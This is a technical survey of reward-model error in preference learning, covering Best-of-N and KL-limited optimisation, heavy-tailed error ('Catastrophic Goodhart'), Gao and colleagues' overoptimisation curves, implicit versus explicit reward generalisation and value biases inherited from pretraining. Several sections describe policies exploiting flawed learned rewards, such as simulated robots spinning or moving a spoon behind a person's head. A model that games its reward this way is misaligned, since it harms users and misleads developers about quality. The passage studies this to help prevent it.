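Comparisons alone can't show both what raters value and how they err. In the NumPy example, an apparent gain of 4.5 could come from 90% trust and a true value of 5, or from 50% trust and a true value of 9. In the sycophancy example, a preference of 0.3 for agreement could come from a bias of 1.3 towards agreement and a true difference of 1 in the opposite direction, or from a bias of 0.3 and no true difference.

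Some conclusions don't require a model of the rater's error. A developer can predict whether optimisation will increase or decrease agreement from the learned reward and the base model's responses alone, and can calculate the minimal penalty from the same information. The theorem on deceptive inflation and overjustification holds whatever the rater believes, but a developer needs the true utility to tell which of the two has occurred, or by how much. Recovering the true reward requires a model of the rater's error in both examples.

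Lang and colleagues suggest combining many cheap labels based on partial observation with a few expensive ones based on full observation. Researchers could also use the expensive labels to estimate the error. If inspecting the machine showed that a silent NumPy installation was worth 5, the apparent gain of 4.5 would imply 90% trust. If experts preferred the agreeing response in 27% of mixed pairs and ordinary raters preferred it in 57%, the difference in log-odds would be about 1.3, the bias in the example. This second estimate works only if the experts don't share the ordinary raters' taste for agreement.

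## What happens when the learned reward is maximised

A reward model can order most pairs correctly and still rank a bad response first, as in the earlier example of 100 responses. When a developer searches for the highest-scoring response, the one they find may score highest because it is good or because of an error in the reward model. We can study how often each happens by writing the learned reward as U = V + X, where V is true utility and X is the error.

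### Best-of-N with Gaussian error

If V and X are independent and both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, this reward model orders 75% of pairs correctly.

The true utility behind a given score follows from a short argument. V − U/2 equals (V − X)/2. Because V and X have the same variance, V − X is uncorrelated with V + X, and for Gaussian variables this means that the two are independent. Knowing the score therefore says nothing about V − U/2, whose average is 0, and so

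average of V, given U = U/2

When the variances are equal, half of the search's gain in score is real and half is error. When they are unequal, the factor ½ becomes Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives this formula for selection on a noisy reward.

The highest of 16 standard normal draws is 1.77 on average. U has a standard deviation of √2, so best-of-16 selection reaches an average of 2.50 in learned reward and 1.25 in true utility, compared with a true utility of 1.77 with a perfect reward model.

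The usual measure of how hard a search has pressed is its KL divergence from the original language model. For Best-of-N it follows from the density of the winner's rank, N u^(N−1), derived earlier for Best-of-N data. KL divergence is the average log of the ratio between the new density and the old one, which is 1, so

KL = ln N + (N − 1) · (average of ln u) = ln N − (N − 1)/N

because ln u averages −1/N under the new density. For N = 16 this is 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.84. The formula assumes that every individual response is rare. If the language model often repeats itself, the divergence is smaller.

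A second reward model scores 99% of responses exactly right and overrates the other 1%, chosen regardless of quality, by 10 units. It orders 99% of pairs correctly.

| N | KL divergence | Learned reward, Gaussian error | True utility, Gaussian error (75% accurate) | True utility, rare large error (99% accurate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.51 |
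| 200 | 4.30 | 3.88 | 1.94 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 1.50 |

The more accurate model is better for small N and much worse for large N. It usually overrates one or two responses out of 200, and one of these is always selected. The true utility of the selected response recovers at N = 1,000 only because about ten responses are then overrated by the same amount, so the bonus doesn't affect which of them is selected.

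With Gaussian error, by contrast, more search always helps. Reweighting responses by e^(kU), as in the derivation of DPO, gives the largest gain in true utility for a KL budget K. It moves the average of V from 0 to k at a divergence of k², so the gain is exactly √K. At K = 1.84, this is 1.35, slightly more than the 1.25 from Best-of-16. If reward models had Gaussian error, a developer could expect true utility to rise by about half as much as the learned reward, however long the search continued.

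### Errors with a heavy tail

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study what happens when very large errors are more common than in a Gaussian distribution. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t eventually falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−ct). For example, an error that exceeds t with probability 1/t³ is heavy-tailed, while a Gaussian error is light-tailed.

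When V is standard normal and independent of the error, the average true utility of responses that score u is, in both cases, the rate at which the logarithm of the density of scores falls at u. With Gaussian error, the log density is −u²/4 plus a constant, which falls at the rate u/2, as before. With the 1/t³ tail, the density for large u is roughly proportional to u^(−4), so its logarithm falls at the rate 4/u. Responses that score 10 then have an average true utility of about 0.4, and those that score 100 average about 0.04. The top score among 1,000 responses would be around 11, so Best-of-1,000 would get a true utility of roughly 0.4, compared with 2.29 under Gaussian error.

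This is because a huge error is by far the most likely explanation for a score of 100. A utility high enough to produce that score has a probability of around e^(−5000). Even a utility of 5 is too rare to be offset by the slightly higher probability of an error of 95 rather than 100. Among responses with this score, V therefore has nearly its ordinary distribution. Kwa and colleagues prove that, if V and X are independent and the tail of X is sufficiently heavier than that of V, the average true utility of responses scoring above t returns to its original value as t grows.

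One might hope that a penalty on KL divergence prevents this. Their other main result is that it needn't. Take the 1/t³ error again and raise the probability that it exceeds t to c/t, leaving everything else in proportion. This costs a divergence of roughly

(c/t) · ln(1 / P(X > t))

With an exponential tail, the logarithm is t, so the divergence stays at about c however large t becomes. As t increases, the divergence grows for a Gaussian tail and shrinks to zero for a heavy one. In the heavy-tailed case with c = 100 and t = 1,000,000, one response in 10,000 has a very large error. The average learned reward rises by about 150, but the language model stays close to the original, with a divergence of only 0.003. A Gaussian true utility can rise by at most √(2K) at divergence K, whatever its relation to the error, so here it can rise by at most 0.08.

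Such a model is one of many with a high reward, and Kwa and colleagues point out that training may not find it. They think reward and divergence are more likely to grow together.

They prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of utility, and utility has no upper limit, true utility grows without limit as the KL penalty is relaxed. The reweighting factor splits into two parts, e^(k(V+X)) = e^(kV) · e^(kX), which act separately on utility V and error X. Utility therefore changes exactly as it would under a perfect reward model, and the error only uses up part of the KL budget. This requires the average of e^(kX) to be finite, but for a heavy-tailed error it is infinite at every positive k.

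Independence matters as much as the tail. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which V is standard normal and the error is zero except when V lies between −1 and 1, where it is Gaussian with variance 4. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of utility. Yet responses scoring above 1 have an average true utility of 0.74, and those scoring above 4 only 0.32, because mediocre responses are the only ones whose scores vary enough to get that high. (The paper puts the limit for extreme scores at 0. It is 1, since a mediocre response near the top of its range needs slightly less luck, but the conclusion that utility stays bounded is right.)

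Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models have heavy tails, using two models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each, and also used the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by Llama-7B-chat. The scores looked roughly normal, except that the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They then searched for high-scoring sequences with a method for finding adversarial text. The best one was so improbable under the language model that producing it 1% of the time would require a divergence of 13.35, and doing so would raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

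This is decent evidence against heavy tails in those two models. But it is only indirect evidence about the error, because it concerns total scores, and the search covered a tiny part of all possible texts. Capping the reward would rule out the problem, but it has a drawback in settings where outcomes themselves are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of stock trading, where a capped reward would give an agent no incentive to seek huge gains or avoid huge losses.

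### The rise and fall of true reward

Gao and colleagues had already measured what happens when a language model is optimised against a learned reward. Collecting enough human labels would have been too expensive, so they replaced the human raters with a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels and optimised a language model against each of them by Best-of-N or reinforcement learning.

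True reward first rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b for coefficients that depend on the reward model, they fitted

Best-of-N: true reward = d (a − b d)

reinforcement learning: true reward = d (a − b ln d)

The term a·d is the square-root growth of the Gaussian setup, where ideal reweighting would give a = 1 and b = 0. The first curve peaks at d = a/2b, where the true reward is a²/4b. If a were 1 and b were 0.2, the peak would be at d = 2.5, which is a divergence of 6.25, or about N = 1,400. The true reward there would be 1.25, and the gain would fall to zero at a divergence of 25. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the second curve can't be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

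The team chose the Best-of-N curve using N up to 1,000 and then found that it predicted the results up to N = 60,000, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to data already seen. With larger reward models, the coefficient a increased smoothly and b decreased. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 the reward models were barely better than chance. A larger language model started from a higher level, so it gained less from optimisation, and it peaked at almost the same divergence.

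Penalising KL divergence during reinforcement learning did not measurably change the true reward reached at a given divergence, and had the same effect as stopping earlier. Reinforcement learning diverged much further than the other method, both to improve the true reward and before starting to reduce it, so a divergence that is safe for one method may not be safe for the other.

Independent Gaussian error can't produce a fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the training data. They suggest answer length as an example, since longer answers may be better within the ordinary range but not beyond it. After finding light tails, Kwa and colleagues likewise think that errors in real reward models depend on utility. Neither team tested its explanation directly.

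The synthetic rater simplifies the problem by giving labels without noise, disagreement or cycles. It is also right by definition, which removes any gap between what raters choose and what people want, such as when raters favour answers that agree with them or see only part of the outcome. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation. They also warn that reward models may resemble one another, and theirs all had the same architecture. Errors shared by the rater and the reward models trained on its labels would count as true reward, so the measured fall in true reward would be too small.

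### How the peak depends on the number of comparisons

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of data changes the curves. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their toy model, every possible response has an independent Gaussian utility with variance 1, and the developer has n comparisons and a KL budget K. If every response is a possible answer to the prompt, no method can gain more than

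√( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2n) } )

The part with K is the limit on a Gaussian utility used above. The part with n arises because the comparisons involve at most 2n responses and, since utilities are independent, contain no information about any others. The developer can therefore do no better than find the best of those 2n, and the highest of 2n standard normal draws is at most about √(2 ln 2n).

A thousand comparisons thus allow a gain of at most 3.9, and a million allow at most 5.4, which is less than 40% more. Aouad and colleagues also prove that a developer who takes √(2n) responses and compares every pair can come within a factor of about √2 of the limit when K and n are large. The result also holds with Bradley–Terry noise. They advise letting the KL budget grow in line with ln n.

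The theory explains a plateau in true utility better than it explains a fall. The reward model in the proof scores each response by its expected utility given the comparisons, and maximising such a score with a larger budget can never lower the expected true utility. A fall therefore has to come from some other kind of error. Like the earlier models with a separate score for every response, this model has no features to generalise from.

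This experiment is a larger version of the 2022 experiment. A reward model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 pairs, and Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters learned from them. For each trained model, the team recorded the highest true reward that Best-of-N reached at any N up to 8,192. For the smallest model, √(ln n) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks across ten training sets, compared with 80% for √n and 57% for n.

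But plain ln n explained 99.0%. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, ln n only doubles, and over that range it is almost a straight-line function of its square root. With noisy labels, ln n fitted the smallest model slightly better. The square root was the better fit for the two larger models when labels were noiseless, by a statistically significant margin. So the evidence is strong that returns diminish roughly logarithmically, but much weaker on the exact formula. The team increased n by adding prompts, always with 300 comparisons each, so the growth may partly reflect a greater variety of prompts. A real developer can't choose N by looking at the true reward, so these peaks are upper limits on what a developer would achieve in practice.

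Newer work has also found the fall, without depending on a synthetic rater. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a small Llama model write up to 512 solutions to each problem in three sets of reasoning tasks, used a public reward model to pick one, and checked its answer. On the school maths problems of GSM8K, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 solutions. On a set of harder and more varied tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%, so the solution the reward model picked from 512 was almost always wrong. According to Aouad and colleagues, Rafailov and others found a similar rise and fall in 2024 for methods such as DPO.

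### Low average error and a bad choice

A three-response example is enough to reproduce the whole curve. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, supposes that the learned reward is 0.6 times the probability that a response is acceptable plus 0.4 times a spurious score.

| Response | Share of the model's output | Acceptable | Spurious score | Learned reward |
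|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

When two different responses are drawn from this model, the learned reward orders them correctly 92% of the time, because they are nearly always the first and second responses. But the third response, which is the worst, has the highest learned reward. As k increases, reweighting by e^(kr) at first shifts probability from the second response to the first, and only later to the third.

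| Strength of optimisation, k | KL divergence | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 0.47 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| 200 | 2.30 | 0.55 |
| No limit | 3.91 | 0.40 |

The rewards of the first and third responses differ by only 0.02, so k has to be large before the difference matters. Best-of-N runs into the same problem sooner because it depends only on the order of the rewards, and from N = 19 it does worse than a single random response. Gans proves that acceptability must eventually fall in this example and concludes that a developer who can't select among outputs afterwards should optimise more gently. The table supports this, although some optimisation was better than none.

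How small must the average error be before a bad choice becomes impossible? Let e be the average size of the error over the model's ordinary responses, and q the probability of its rarest response. The regret, meaning the utility lost by picking the highest-scoring response instead of the best one, can't exceed the reward model's underestimate of the best response plus its overestimate of the chosen one. Each of these contributes to e in proportion to its response's probability, which is at least q. Therefore

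regret ≤ e/q

For three responses that each have a probability of at least 2%, an average error of 0.001 limits the regret to 0.05. For a language model, a typical paragraph may have a probability far below 10^(−20), which makes the limit too large to be useful. A better proof would not fix this. Suppose a response is worse than the best by G and has a probability below e/G. An error just above G on that response alone ranks it first and keeps the average error below e. A low test error therefore guarantees low regret only when it is much smaller than the probability of every response that the search could pick.

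A KL limit restricts the search, but it can still allow a model to return misjudged responses often. Suppose the reward model is badly wrong on 1% of responses. Best-of-16 sampling, which has a KL divergence of 1.84, returns one of them at most 15% of the time. A language model trained to the same divergence could return them 55% of the time if training changed the model only by making those responses more likely.

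### High accuracy and poor behaviour in simulated robots

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found the same combination of high accuracy and bad choices in simulated control tasks. A robot had to reach a target, feed a person with a spoon or scratch an itch on a person's arm. The team used the true reward to label comparisons between recorded attempts, and trained a neural reward model on 52,326 of these comparisons. The model's inputs contained everything needed to work out the true reward, along with nuisance variables such as joint angles. The team then trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true one.

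| Task | Accuracy on unseen comparisons | Success, trained on learned reward | Success, trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In every task, the failing robot scored higher on the learned reward than the successful one, so its failure can't be explained by unfinished training. In the reaching task, an arm that folded up and spun scored 45, while the arm that reached the target scored 3.4.

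In the feeding task, the true reward depends on the distance between spoon and mouth, but the reward model learned to give higher reward for a lower signed difference in position. The two quantities agree when the spoon is in front of the face, and in the recorded attempts it nearly always approached from there. They disagree behind the head, and the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the head because the learned reward kept rising. The error came from low connectivity between the training pairs and the behaviour that matters, and held-out comparisons from the same source can't reveal it.

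Nuisance variables made this worse. When the team removed joint angles and speeds from the inputs in the reaching task, the robot's performance improved drastically, and the more of them the team left in, the worse the robot did. Removing them also raised test accuracy slightly, so the data contained some evidence that they were irrelevant. Across the experiments, though, accuracy did not reliably predict behaviour. Some reward models with over 99% accuracy produced robots that performed badly, and a few changes that raised accuracy made behaviour worse.

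This outcome is more likely because the recorded attempts came from adding random noise to a competent robot. Noise produces clumsy attempts that are easy to tell from good ones, and it rarely produces a deliberate spin. The accuracy figures are high partly because the comparisons were easy. Tien and colleagues recommend collecting new comparisons while the robot learns, so that raters see the strange behaviour and can mark it down. Gao and colleagues estimated how much this might help language models. If the coefficients of their reinforcement learning curve stayed the same in every round, k rounds would add b·d·ln k to the true reward, but they didn't test this.

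### Pessimism about unfamiliar responses

Another remedy is to lower the score of any response on which the reward model may be wrong. The cautious reward models that scored each response by the 1st percentile of its estimated utility did this for disagreement among raters. Yu and colleagues do it for responses unlike those the reward model knows, and select the response with the highest value of

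learned reward − λ · uncertainty

In Gans's example, a penalty only slightly larger than 0.02 on the rare third response would make the first one win.

To measure uncertainty, Yu and colleagues train a second network to predict the features at one of the reward model's layers, using ordinary responses from the language model and no new labels. The uncertainty is the squared prediction error, which should be small for text like the training examples and large for unfamiliar text.

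They support it with a proof that, when the true reward is linear and suitable conditions hold, the pessimistic choice beats ordinary Best-of-N by an amount that grows at least as fast as √(ln N). The pessimistic choice's shortfall from the truly best of the N responses also becomes negligible relative to that response's utility. The team describes the assumptions as "necessarily somewhat strong".

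The Gaussian setup illustrates both parts of the theorem's conclusion and the kind of condition that matters. Suppose V and X are two visible features of a response and the penalty is λX², so the quantity to maximise is V + X − λX². Since X − λX² cannot exceed 1/(4λ), a large total requires a large V. As N grows, the true utility of the chosen response approaches that of the best available response, which grows like √(2 ln N). Ordinary Best-of-N achieves 71% of that.

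If the penalty instead treats all unusual responses alike, as λ(V² + X²) does, the total is highest when V and X are both 1/(2λ), so an unusually good response loses because it is unusual. With λ = ½, true utility settles at 1 as N grows, below what ordinary Best-of-16 achieves. Pessimism therefore works if the uncertainty measure depends on the features behind the error and largely not on those behind true quality. Novelty alone couldn't separate the two in this setup, because large values of V and X are equally common among ordinary responses.

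The method considerably reduced the damage in the experiments. The second network trained only on GSM8K solutions, so the other two datasets test whether it generalises.

| Selection by | GSM8K, peak | GSM8K, N = 512 | MATH-500, peak | MATH-500, N = 512 | BigBench-Hard, peak | BigBench-Hard, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% | 71.5% | 11.5% | 8.5% | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6% | 81.1% | 12.3% | 10.1% | 18.5% | 11.0% |
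| Penalty alone | 81.3% | 80.3% | 13.6% | 11.9% | 22.9% | 22.1% |

The last row is the most informative because it shows that, on two of the three sets, choosing the most familiar-looking response and ignoring the reward model worked better than combining the two. On those sets, the reward model added more error than information, and the benefit came from avoiding odd responses. The combination did best only on GSM8K, which is the case the theory addresses.

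The choice of features also mattered. The best accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512 was 81.0% when the second network had to predict the reward model's own features, but 74.9% when it had to predict the output of a random network. This fits the condition from the Gaussian setup, because the reward model's features are more likely to include whatever misleads it. The evidence comes from one small language model, mainly with a reward model from 2023, on problems with checkable answers, where typical solutions are often correct. For an open-ended request, where the best response may be unlike anything the model usually writes, the same penalty could do more harm than good.

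## Neural reward models that learn their own features

The linear toy models fix the features before training and learn only their weights. A real reward model starts with features that a language model learned in pretraining, and training on comparisons usually changes both the features and their weights. No general formula gives the result. The closest analyses freeze the features and train only the last layer, then check on language models whether the conclusions hold when the whole network is trained.

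### How one comparison changes the score of an unseen response

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of getting a score from the same network. An explicit reward model calculates u · h, where h is the network's representation of the combined prompt and response and u is a list of weights. DPO's implicit reward is β log(p/p₀). Researchers had already noticed that implicit reward models tend to generalise worse, even though both kinds can start from the same language model and train on the same data with the same loss.

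For the explicit kind, one training step of size η on a single comparison changes the score of any other response by

η · σ(−margin) · h(other) · [h(preferred) − h(rejected)]

A response's reward rises if its representation is closer to that of the preferred response than to that of the rejected one, even if it shares no words with either.

The implicit reward behaves differently, and the simplest case is a response of one token (a word or piece of a word). The language model gives token y a probability proportional to e^(U_y · h), where U_y is a list of weights for that token and h now represents the prompt alone. If ΔU is the change in these weights since the reference model, the difference in implicit reward between tokens a and b is

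r(a) − r(b) = β (ΔU_a − ΔU_b) · h

Training on "Yes" against "No" changes only the weights of those two tokens. If two tokens never occurred in training, ΔU is zero for both, so their scores stay equal. Razin and colleagues count a tie as half right, so accuracy on such pairs is 50% regardless of how long training continues or how good the representations are.

Suppose β is 1, "Yes" and "No" each start with probability 0.4, and "Sure" and "Nope" each start with probability 0.1. In training, "Yes" is preferred to "No". The explicit column shows one step with η = 1, starting from u = 0. The implicit column assumes that training raises U · h by 1 for "Yes" and lowers it by 1 for "No".

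| Answer | Representation of prompt and answer | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | (1, 0.2) | 1 | 0.64 |
| No | (−1, 0.2) | −1 | −1.36 |
| Sure | (0.8, 0.5) | 0.8 | −0.36 |
| Nope | (−0.9, 0.4) | −0.9 | −0.36 |

The explicit reward model ranks "Sure" above "Nope" without having seen either. The implicit one lowers both equally, because raising the probability of "Yes" reduces theirs. The explicit model's ranking depends on the pretrained network, and would be wrong if the network represented "Sure" much like "No".

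### Paraphrases, translations and new subjects

To test this on longer responses, the team trained four small language models on questions asking whether they agreed with a statement. The preferred responses agreed and the rejected ones disagreed, and this time training could change all the parameters. Both kinds of reward model ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still 100% accurate, but the implicit ones were only 2% accurate.

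That is much worse than the 50% in the one-token theorem. In longer responses, each token's probability depends on the tokens before it. Raising the probability of the preferred wording lowers the probability of other wordings in similar contexts, and lowering the probability of the rejected wording raises that of its alternatives. So a paraphrase that agrees can lose reward while one that disagrees gains it.

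The broader test used six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For models trained on UltraFeedback, the changes in wording were paraphrases and translations into French and Spanish, and the new subjects were mathematics and code. For models trained on RewardMATH, the change in wording was a second set of mathematics problems.

| Training data | Test | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy |
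|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same distribution | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Changed wording | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | New subject | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Same distribution | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Changed wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | New subject | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The RewardMATH rows fit the theory well, although the two sets of mathematics problems may differ in more than wording. The UltraFeedback rows are harder to interpret. The explicit models are still more accurate when the wording changes, but their lead shrinks from 10.6 points to 6.3 because they lose 8.7 points and the implicit models lose 4.4. Razin and colleagues also attribute the gap on the ordinary test set to wording, because its responses use different words from the training responses. They have no explanation for why the implicit models do better on new subjects.

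They also prove that an implicit reward model can learn to recognise good responses without learning to write them, so the greater difficulty of writing them doesn't explain the gap. For a margin of δ between correct and incorrect responses, the total probability of correct responses need not grow by more than a factor of e^(δ/β). With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000, so a probability of 10^(−20) could stay below 10^(−15). In an experiment, implicit models learned to recognise routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start. They were 99.3% accurate on new graphs, against 98.0% for explicit models, but never produced a correct route. The reward types also differ in their use of a reference model and of representations from the middle of a response, but neither difference accounted for the gap.

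### Many values in one dataset

In the one-token case, an implicit reward can't generalise to new answers, but it can generalise to new prompts with familiar answers. Im and Li (2024), in *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?*, study how well it does so when the data cover many values, such as risk aversion or open-mindedness. They again freeze the features and use responses of one token. The margin on example j then grows at a rate proportional to the average, over all training examples i, of

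β² σ(−rᵢ) · (overlap of the two response pairs) · (hᵢ · hⱼ)

where rᵢ is the current margin on example i. The overlap is 2 if both examples have the same preferred and rejected tokens, −2 if these are reversed, and 0 if they have no token in common. That zero is the reason why unseen tokens never separate.

Im and Li assume K values. Each value has one cluster of statements that express it, centred at b + c, and another of statements that oppose it, centred at b − c. The vector c has length 1 and is perpendicular to the c of every other value. The vector b is the same for all values and has a length between ¼ and ½. Each cluster has Q examples, scattered around its centre by Gaussian noise with standard deviation v in every direction.

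Suppose first that there is no noise and that different values use different tokens. Examples of different values then don't affect one another. Training on one side of a value also raises the margin on the other side, because their preferred tokens are reversed and the product of their representations is negative. When these influences are added up, every margin grows at a rate of β²/K at the start of training. The model therefore takes sixteen times as many steps to reach the same margin with sixteen values as with one.

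With noise and some shared tokens, Im and Li prove that the rate stays between β²/(8K) and 5β²/K until a stopping time at which every training margin lies between 0.027 and 1.10. All training examples are then in the right order, and the error on new prompts is at most

2KQ² e^(−Q/45)

To keep this below 5%, Q has to be about 880 for 10 values, 995 for 100 and 1,110 for 1,000. Im and Li conclude that the number of examples per value must grow with the logarithm of the number of values.

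The bound shows that this many examples would be enough, but fewer might also be enough. The theorem also requires v to be at most 1/(32√Q), or about 0.001 when Q is 880, while the two centres for each value are 2 apart. With clusters that tight, one example from each would be enough to classify nearly every new prompt.

A more serious difficulty is that the bound holds only with probability at least 1 − 8KQ^(9/4) e^(−m), where m is at most Q^(3/4)/256. For 10 values and 880 examples, the subtracted term is over 100 million, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Q would have to exceed about 160,000 for the guarantee to mean anything. These figures are unsuitable for planning a dataset.

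The qualitative claim about speed has better support. In Llama-3.1-8B, statements from different personas share a large component, and once it is subtracted, the remainders are nearly perpendicular to one another, as the model assumes. But Im and Li describe the similarity before subtraction as high, while their limit on b allows a cosine similarity of at most 0.2 between different values. When they trained on 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 personas, margins grew more slowly with more personas, whether they trained the last layer or the whole network. A linear fit in K explained 95–99% of the variation in test error for three language models.

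This agrees with the theory, but unfinished training could produce the same pattern. The comparison of margins used the same number of training steps for every model, and the theory predicts that more values require more steps. To separate the need for data from the need for training time, one would have to train each model until its margins reached the same size.

Stopping early can also leave DPO more likely to write the rejected response, even when it gets the comparison right as a reward model. A margin of at most ln 3 can't reverse the language model's own ranking if the reference model is more than 3^(1/β) times as likely to write the rejected response as the preferred one. With β at 0.1, that factor is 59,049.

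### When a network's Bradley–Terry scores are justified

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, ask why the Bradley–Terry loss should work when each response appears in only one comparison. A typical preference dataset has N/2 comparisons for N responses, but estimating N separate scores takes at least about N log N comparisons. By contrast, the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena had 1.7 million comparisons of 130 language models, or more than 26,000 per model.

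A neural reward model can work with fewer because it predicts the score from a representation of the text, so similar responses pool their evidence. Sun and colleagues prove that its predicted preferences converge to the true ones if the Bradley–Terry model holds and the true reward is a smooth function of a fixed representation. Apart from constants and logarithms, the error shrinks like

n^(−(1+α)s / ((1+α)s + d))

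where n is the number of comparisons, d the number of features, s the smoothness of the reward, and α a measure of how rarely the data contain nearly certain preferences.

With 4,096 features and α and s both equal to 1, halving this error would take 2^2049 times as much data. Even with s = 100, it would take about three million times as much. The theorem justifies the method in principle, but it doesn't explain why reward models work with tens of thousands of comparisons. Preferences may depend on only a few directions in the representation, which would make the effective d much smaller. If the representation omits something raters care about, the assumption fails and more data won't help.

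Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses in the true order, and doesn't need correct Bradley–Terry probabilities. If the better response always has more than an even chance of winning, the true order agrees with more labels than any other, so a flexible learner with enough data could find it just by maximising agreement. Their theorem for imperfect learners is much weaker. It guarantees the right order on even half of all pairs only if the learner agrees with more than 98% of the labels, which is impossible with the noise in their own experiments.

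Best-of-N, which they used for evaluation, depends only on the order of the scores, but training with a KL penalty also depends on the gaps between them. In the earlier example with scores of 0, 1 and 2, training with β at 1 gives the third response a probability of 67%, but scores of 0, 1 and 10 would give it more than 99.9%.

Their alternative is a classifier that takes each response separately and predicts whether it won or lost. The predicted log-odds of winning serve as the response's score. With unlimited data, that score is the log-odds of the response's average win rate, which is its Borda count on a different scale. For responses worth 0, 1 and 2, compared equally often under Bradley–Terry noise, the scores are −1.42, 0 and 1.42, so the order is right but the gaps are 1.42 instead of 1. The method can misorder responses that face different opponents. A response worth 1 that is compared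 only with a response worth 2 wins 27% of the time, while one worth 0 that is compared only with a response worth −1 wins 73%.

The team compared the methods in over 12,000 runs on frozen representations from six language models, with a public reward model as the simulated rater, as in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. They measured the true reward of the best of 500 responses. Classifiers did better overall, and their advantage held for training sets of 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons. The team also varied the share of wrong labels from 5% to 38%. Added noise hurt classifiers less, but Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

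The same experiments also compared responses to different prompts. Raters make fewer mistakes when the gap in utility is larger, and the gap is larger on average when the two responses answer different prompts. Sun and colleagues calculate that, with Gaussian utilities and one level of rater consistency, 67.5% of labels are correct for same-prompt pairs and 72.5% for cross-prompt pairs. The second figure assumes that prompts differ from one another as much as responses to a single prompt do. Reward models trained on cross-prompt pairs did clearly better than those trained on same-prompt pairs, especially when the two responses to each prompt were of similar quality.

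A human rater might find it hard to say whether a good poem is better than accurate tax advice. The simulated rater could compare any two responses because it scores everything on one scale. But if its developers trained it on same-prompt comparisons, as is usual, those data didn't determine how its scores for different prompts relate. The experiment therefore shows that cross-prompt labels are useful if a rater can give them consistently, but whether people can do so has yet to be tested.

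### What a reward model inherits from its base

The formula for the explicit reward suggests how pretraining can affect the result even when the comparisons are identical. Suppose one language model's representation of "love" has a dot product of 0.6 with the feature difference of a training pair, and its representation of "freedom" has 0.3. In another language model, the two values are swapped. Training on that pair would make the first reward model prefer "love" and the second prefer "freedom", although no rater compared the two words.

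In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used ten leading reward models to score the possible one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They compared the rankings of words about agency (success, skill) and communion (love, friendship), taken from a validated list. Reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Gemma did, and communion words lower. For questions about the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

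For the Gemma models, the ten highest-scoring answers included an average of five communion words and no agency words. For the Llama models, they included an average of 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. An earlier study by some of the same people compared two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data but from different base models. The top-scoring answer was "Love" for one and "Freedom" for the other.

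Christian and colleagues found the same split in the language models' own probabilities, before and after instruction training. They also treated Llama as if it were Gemma after preference training, which gives it an implicit reward of log(q/p), where p is Gemma's probability for a word and q is Llama's. This ratio alone is misleading for words that both models would almost never write, so they multiplied it by the average of p and q. A word whose probability rises from 0.2 to 0.5 then scores 0.32, while one that rises from 10^(−12) to 10^(−9) scores almost nothing, although its ratio is much larger. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, and the gap generally grew with model size.

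Differences in how developers trained the reward models could explain these observations. The team therefore trained its own reward models on both bases, using identical data and settings for each, and varied the source and amount of data across runs. It reports that the bias was repeatable and "surprisingly durable". This is good evidence that the base affects what a reward model learns. It's less clear how much the bias matters for ordinary responses, which are much longer than one word and differ in many other ways. The experiments also don't test whether the products in the formula carry the bias.

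### Planting a shortcut in the training data

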